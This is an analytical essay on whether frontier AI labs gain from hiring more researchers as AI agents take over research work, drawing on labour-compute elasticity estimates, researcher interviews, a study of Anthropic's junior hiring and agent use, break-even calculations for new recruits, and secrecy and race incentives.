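The two estimates put rough limits on what hiring can do. Past spending suggests that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models and computing power about two-thirds. If labs divided their budgets sensibly, a 1% increase in labour would raise research effort by about a third of 1%. From that starting point, doubling all research labour with the same chips would raise effort by about 30% if the elasticity is 2.58, by 26% if it is 1, and not at all if it is 0. (Cotra's square-root rule implies 41%.)

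Doubling only the people would do less, because AI supplies part of the labour. In the example with an X of 100, doubling the people raises combined human and AI labour by the equivalent of 23%. With the same chips and either of the two higher elasticities, research effort would rise by only about 7%. If AI labour were unlimited, doubling the people would double the effective supply of labour, and research effort would rise by the full 26% to 30%.

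Chan and colleagues give a reason to think labour matters more than this. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's researchers. That is plausible, but losing researchers can slow research much more than adding them speeds it up. If salaries are a third of spending and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.61, a lab would do about 31% as much research with a tenth of its researchers, but only about 1.6 times as much with ten times as many.

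Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which labs randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### What researchers at the labs expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) comes closest to such a survey. It reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its computing power for experiments and training grew at the usual rate.

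The researchers thought progress might be between two and 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. In their individual answers, the most cautious expected three years of normal progress to take two years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three.

If each doubling of labour raised the pace of progress by the same proportion, these answers would imply a speedup of 7% to 36% per doubling. The first doubling might help more, since the shortage of chips would get worse with each one. On the other hand, adding researchers might help less than these answers imply, because the imagined copies also think faster, which avoids some of the difficulty of coordinating a larger group. One researcher warned that development at real companies sometimes "slows down the more engineers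 you add to a project".

They disagreed about how much better the choice of experiments could be, which affects how much labs would gain by hiring people with good judgement. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a team that found more of those would gain a great deal. They also expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because coding time limits small experiments and the supply of chips limits large ones. Coding agents have since removed much of the coding time, so the remaining delays probably come more often from chips or judgement.

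Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place before labs had agents that could do hours of research work. The interviews are better evidence of why computing power limits research than of how large the limit is.

### Hiring measured against better models

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which acceleration fell just short of sustaining itself, also helps compare hiring with improvements in AI. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency had been growing about threefold a year. Staff and experiment compute had each grown at about the same rate, so efficiency grew about as fast as research effort. They call the ratio of these two growth rates the return to research and set it at 1.

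With the same figures and staff at a third of spending, a lab that stopped adding people while its experiment compute kept tripling every year would eventually improve its algorithms about 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold. If it instead increased its staff ninefold every year, its algorithms would eventually improve about 4.3-fold a year.

The 15% threshold is based on the return to research and an estimate that 1% more training compute raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. The estimate that each point had raised it by 9% is based on reports from Anthropic engineers that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated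 the effect.

If the figure of 9% a point is accurate, doubling the researchers in the example, which adds 23% to capacity, is equivalent to a gain of about 2.4 points. The 16-point gain took less than 19 months, so better models would give a lab the same benefit in under three months. If AI actually only doubled the engineers' productivity, the same hiring would be equivalent to nearly five points, or between five and six months of model progress.

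## Do labs want more researchers as AI takes over their tasks?

Anthropic is still adding technical staff quickly, but a much smaller share of the new hires are junior, and some managers have cut back on hiring because of AI. A lab might decide to stop hiring researchers if a few months of model improvements could help it as much as doubling its number of researchers.

### What Anthropic found about its own staff

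Wilmers and colleagues drew on Anthropic's employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, internal messages and staff surveys, and interviewed 17 employees. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In other departments, juniors remained about a quarter of both hires and staff, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR.

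A group's headcount can grow while its share of staff shrinks. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as saying that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that technical hiring kept growing, though more slowly than hiring in sales, finance and recruiting. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of all staff. If the technical and junior shares changed over the same period in which the company tripled (the periods don't match exactly), technical staff grew about 2.8-fold, with juniors growing about 1.8-fold and more senior people threefold. Juniors' share fell more sharply among new technical hires, so Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to keep taking on as many juniors as before.

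These figures also suggest that the research workforce grew faster than the cautious estimate of 1.6-fold a year, unless engineers account for most of the increase.

In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began to talk about needing fewer juniors. One employee said the improvement in Claude's performance engineering (making code run faster) changed "what we were looking for" almost overnight. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior posts a lower priority. In a survey that month, most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said it had led them to hire fewer people. The survey didn't measure how many posts were affected, because a manager who dropped one planned hire counted the same as one who dropped ten.

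Over the same period, agents did much more of the work. By August, they worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and in the research organisation they worked 19 hours for every employee hour. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that an employee had started. They summed the time of all agents in a session, left out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumed a 40-hour week for employees. One researcher who runs ten agents for an hour therefore adds ten agent-hours, even if nine produce nothing useful.

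### Doubts about the study

The study appeared ten days before Anthropic filed to go public. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study read like the work of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had checked it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found it strange to describe people as a bottleneck and called it shortsighted to hire fewer beginners while handing software work to AI.

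These objections cast more doubt on whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring than on the figures. Anthropic had an interest in crediting its own product with the change, but misreporting its workforce just before a share sale would have been a serious risk. A lab that becomes rich and famous can also attract more experienced people, so it might have hired fewer juniors even without AI. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that employers in the wider economy sometimes blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway.

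Two details suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. Job postings for junior technical staff fell most sharply after December 2025, about when managers began to discuss the change, and the junior share barely changed in departments where agents had taken over less of the work. Neither detail rules out that Anthropic also became more attractive to experienced engineers at the same time.

The evidence that agents raised output has a similar weakness. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not, counting someone as a user from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Engineers added much more code after they started, and Anthropic deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But engineers chose when to start, and those with a large coding project ahead had more reason to start then. The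 study also doesn't measure whether the extra code improved Anthropic's models.

### Does scarce attention call for more people?

If agents spend about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, an obvious response is to hire more people. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. Each new employee would then add far more than before. But a month later, Amodei warned that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) also leaves open whether the need for people holds back AI's benefits or multiplies them.

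The 80% figure is weak evidence of lost research. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the company. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee because the chips that run it can serve other sessions. If an engineer keeps five sessions open and attends to one at a time, each will spend most of its time waiting, but the work left undone may be the least valuable.

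Reading time is another measure of the shortage. At 250 words a minute, an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read the more than six million words their agents wrote in a week. That is full-time work for over ten people. No lab would hire that many readers for each engineer, so Anthropic's staff have built tools to reduce the reading. One agent sorts requests from other agents, and some agents review others' work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

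Many of the requests that agents send to people are also trivial. One engineer compared the agents to children who treat an unopened juice box as the same kind of emergency as a bleeding finger. A junior could handle the trivial requests, but better models probably will too, so a lab has little reason to train someone to do it.

The requests that remain are about what to do next or whether to believe a result. Interviewers' score cards for thousands of people hired since 2024 show Anthropic putting more weight on judgement and the ability to work alone, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein attributes this to agents, which can now do the well-defined tasks that companies used to give juniors but can't replace senior engineers' judgement. This explanation fits the hiring figures better than a general shortage of people does. If Anthropic mainly needed more people to direct agents, it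 would have less reason to turn away juniors, who cost less and are easier to find. The threefold growth in senior technical staff suggests that it still wanted many more people who could decide what to do next and whether to believe a result.

### Evidence from other companies

The evidence from other labs is more limited. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial tracker of job listings, found 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026, slightly more than the 700 or so implied by the March count. Several research listings had been open for more than two years. OpenAI may have struggled to fill them, or it may leave general listings up to collect applications, so these listings are poor evidence of a shortage.

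Anthropic's ratio of agent time to human time in research was about six times the ratio OpenAI reported for the same month. The gap may come largely from how each company counts agents that start other agents, and it is too uncertain to show that OpenAI needs its researchers' attention less.

Meta's recruiting in 2025 and Google's payments for small teams are also consistent with labs being short of people with good judgement rather than staff in general, though Google wanted the teams' technology as well.

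Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of them said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company planned to hire over 90% fewer document reviewers after an agent took over the checking. The amount of work at an ordinary business, such as the number of documents to review, is more or less fixed, whereas a frontier lab can nearly always find another experiment worth running. A lab is therefore more likely to use the time AI saves to do more research than to shrink its staff.

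### Is it worth hiring someone whose job AI will soon do?

A manager deciding whether to hire has to guess how long the job will last. If a recruit needs six months to make up for the research time colleagues spend on training, but AI can do the job after five, the lab would have done more research without the recruit.

The table gives a rough estimate of the net gain from one recruit, in months of an experienced researcher's work, if AI takes over the job after a given time and the recruit then has nothing else to do. It uses the interview and teaching times from the earlier example of a lab that adds 500 people, with three months of recruiting and six of ramp-up. The third column assumes that the people who interview and teach are three times as valuable as the recruit will become, because everyone else has to wait for their decisions.

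| Time from decision to hire until AI can do the job | Net gain if everyone's time is worth the same | Net gain if teachers' time is worth three times as much | Cost of employing the recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | −0.5 | −2.3 | $200,000 |
| 6 months | −0.4 | −2.6 | $300,000 |
| 9 months | 1.9 | −0.4 | $600,000 |
| 12 months | 4.9 | 2.6 | $900,000 |
| 24 months | 16.9 | 14.6 | $2.1 million |

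A new hire breaks even after just under seven months if everyone's time has the same value, and after more than nine months if teachers' time is worth three times as much. The second figure is probably more realistic for a lab short of senior judgement. Such a lab would get less research done if it hired in the last nine months before automation, unless it could find people who needed much less teaching.

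The cost column uses a round figure of $100,000 a month. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost more than that on average. Researchers probably cost more than the average employee, and the figure doesn't include any payment to lure someone from a rival.

A manager can't know when AI will be able to do a job, but hiring someone whom AI soon replaces loses much less work than failing to hire someone who would have been useful for longer. Suppose AI will take over the job in either five months or 24. If everyone's time is worth the same, hiring increases the expected amount of work done as long as the chance of 24 months is at least 3%. If the time of the staff who train new hires is worth three times as much, that chance has to be at least about 14%. On this reasoning, a lab should keep hiring even if it thinks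 a fast takeoff is likely.

But the calculation treats a month of research in two years' time as equal to a month now. A lab that expects the next few months to determine who wins the race would care much more about the early loss. It could also wait three months to see whether automation stalls before hiring. It would then give up some of the later gain, but hiring wouldn't take up any of its experts' time today.

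Anthropic's employees seem to expect their work to last for some time. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,334 employees surveyed by the company expected, on average, that AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, which would leave a quarter for people. But the average includes sales and legal staff as well as researchers, and it is weak evidence about any particular task.

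A recruit may also stay useful after AI takes over the original job. When Claude began writing the short pieces of text on Anthropic's website, the team that had written them moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change department in a given month than in 2025. A manager should therefore consider how soon AI could do everything a candidate might do, which favours people with broad judgement over specialists in a single task. Labs can also move existing staff instead of hiring, since they already know the company and need less teaching. However, staff who move from copywriting can't supply much research judgement.

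If automation takes years, labs that refuse to train juniors will be short of senior people later. Hochstein makes this objection to the decline in junior training across software generally. In a fast takeoff, those juniors would not have become senior in time even if labs had trained them.

### Secrecy

Each new researcher could take a lab's methods to a competitor, and California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses makes that easy. The danger grows as the methods become more valuable. It also grows with the number of people who know about them, even if each person is unlikely to leak. As a hypothetical example, suppose each person who knows about an important advance has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing it on during the months when it matters. The chance of a leak is then about 5% if 100 people know, 36% if 900 know, and 59% if 1,800 know.

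A lab could respond by hiring freely and letting only a small group see its best unreleased models and methods, but the newcomers would then be less useful. A researcher who can't see the latest training results may choose an experiment that the restricted work has made pointless. Newcomers would also have weaker agents than colleagues with access to the best model.

Secrecy also conflicts with how Anthropic now works. Its agents brief employees from messages and documents, so the agents can't use anything said in an unrecorded meeting. Wilmers and colleagues found that private work had become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Closing off more of its work would make a lab's people and agents less effective when delays would hurt it most. The lab might prefer to keep a smaller research staff and trust everyone on it.

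### Why a lab in a race might hire anyway

A lab that fears losing to a rival may find even a small gain worth the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

At $1.2 million a person, doubling Anthropic's research workforce of between 900 and 2,100 would cost $1.1 billion to $2.5 billion a year, no more than 2% of the company's cash and short-term investments. If Anthropic had to double pay for both current and new researchers to attract that many people, the extra cost would be about $3 billion to $8 billion a year.

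In the example from the last section, doubling the number of researchers raised research effort by about 7% if the lab had the same number of chips. If progress sped up by the same percentage, the lab would be three or four weeks further ahead after a year. Duplicated work and time spent training the new researchers would shrink that lead, but a company that expected to lose everything by coming second might still pay several billion dollars to gain a week or two.

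Hiring from a rival also slows the rival down. Suppose two labs each have 100 people who can choose important experiments, and ten move from one lab to the other. The hiring lab now has 110 such people, 10% more than before and 22% more than its rival's 90. This may be a large part of why labs pay so much for a few senior researchers.

Money does less to overcome the shortage of people who can train new hires. A lab can double its pay offers immediately, but it can't buy more hours from the people who know how its current models work, and teaching would take up some of those hours in the months when their decisions mattered most. A lab in a race therefore has good reason to pay almost any price for someone who could help within weeks, but much less reason to hire hundreds of promising people who would need half a year to become useful.

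In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for the whole industry to slow down, on the same day that the company released its figures on agents (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). If labs agreed to slow down, they would have more time to train people, and it would be worth hiring the recruits they now reject for taking too long to become useful.
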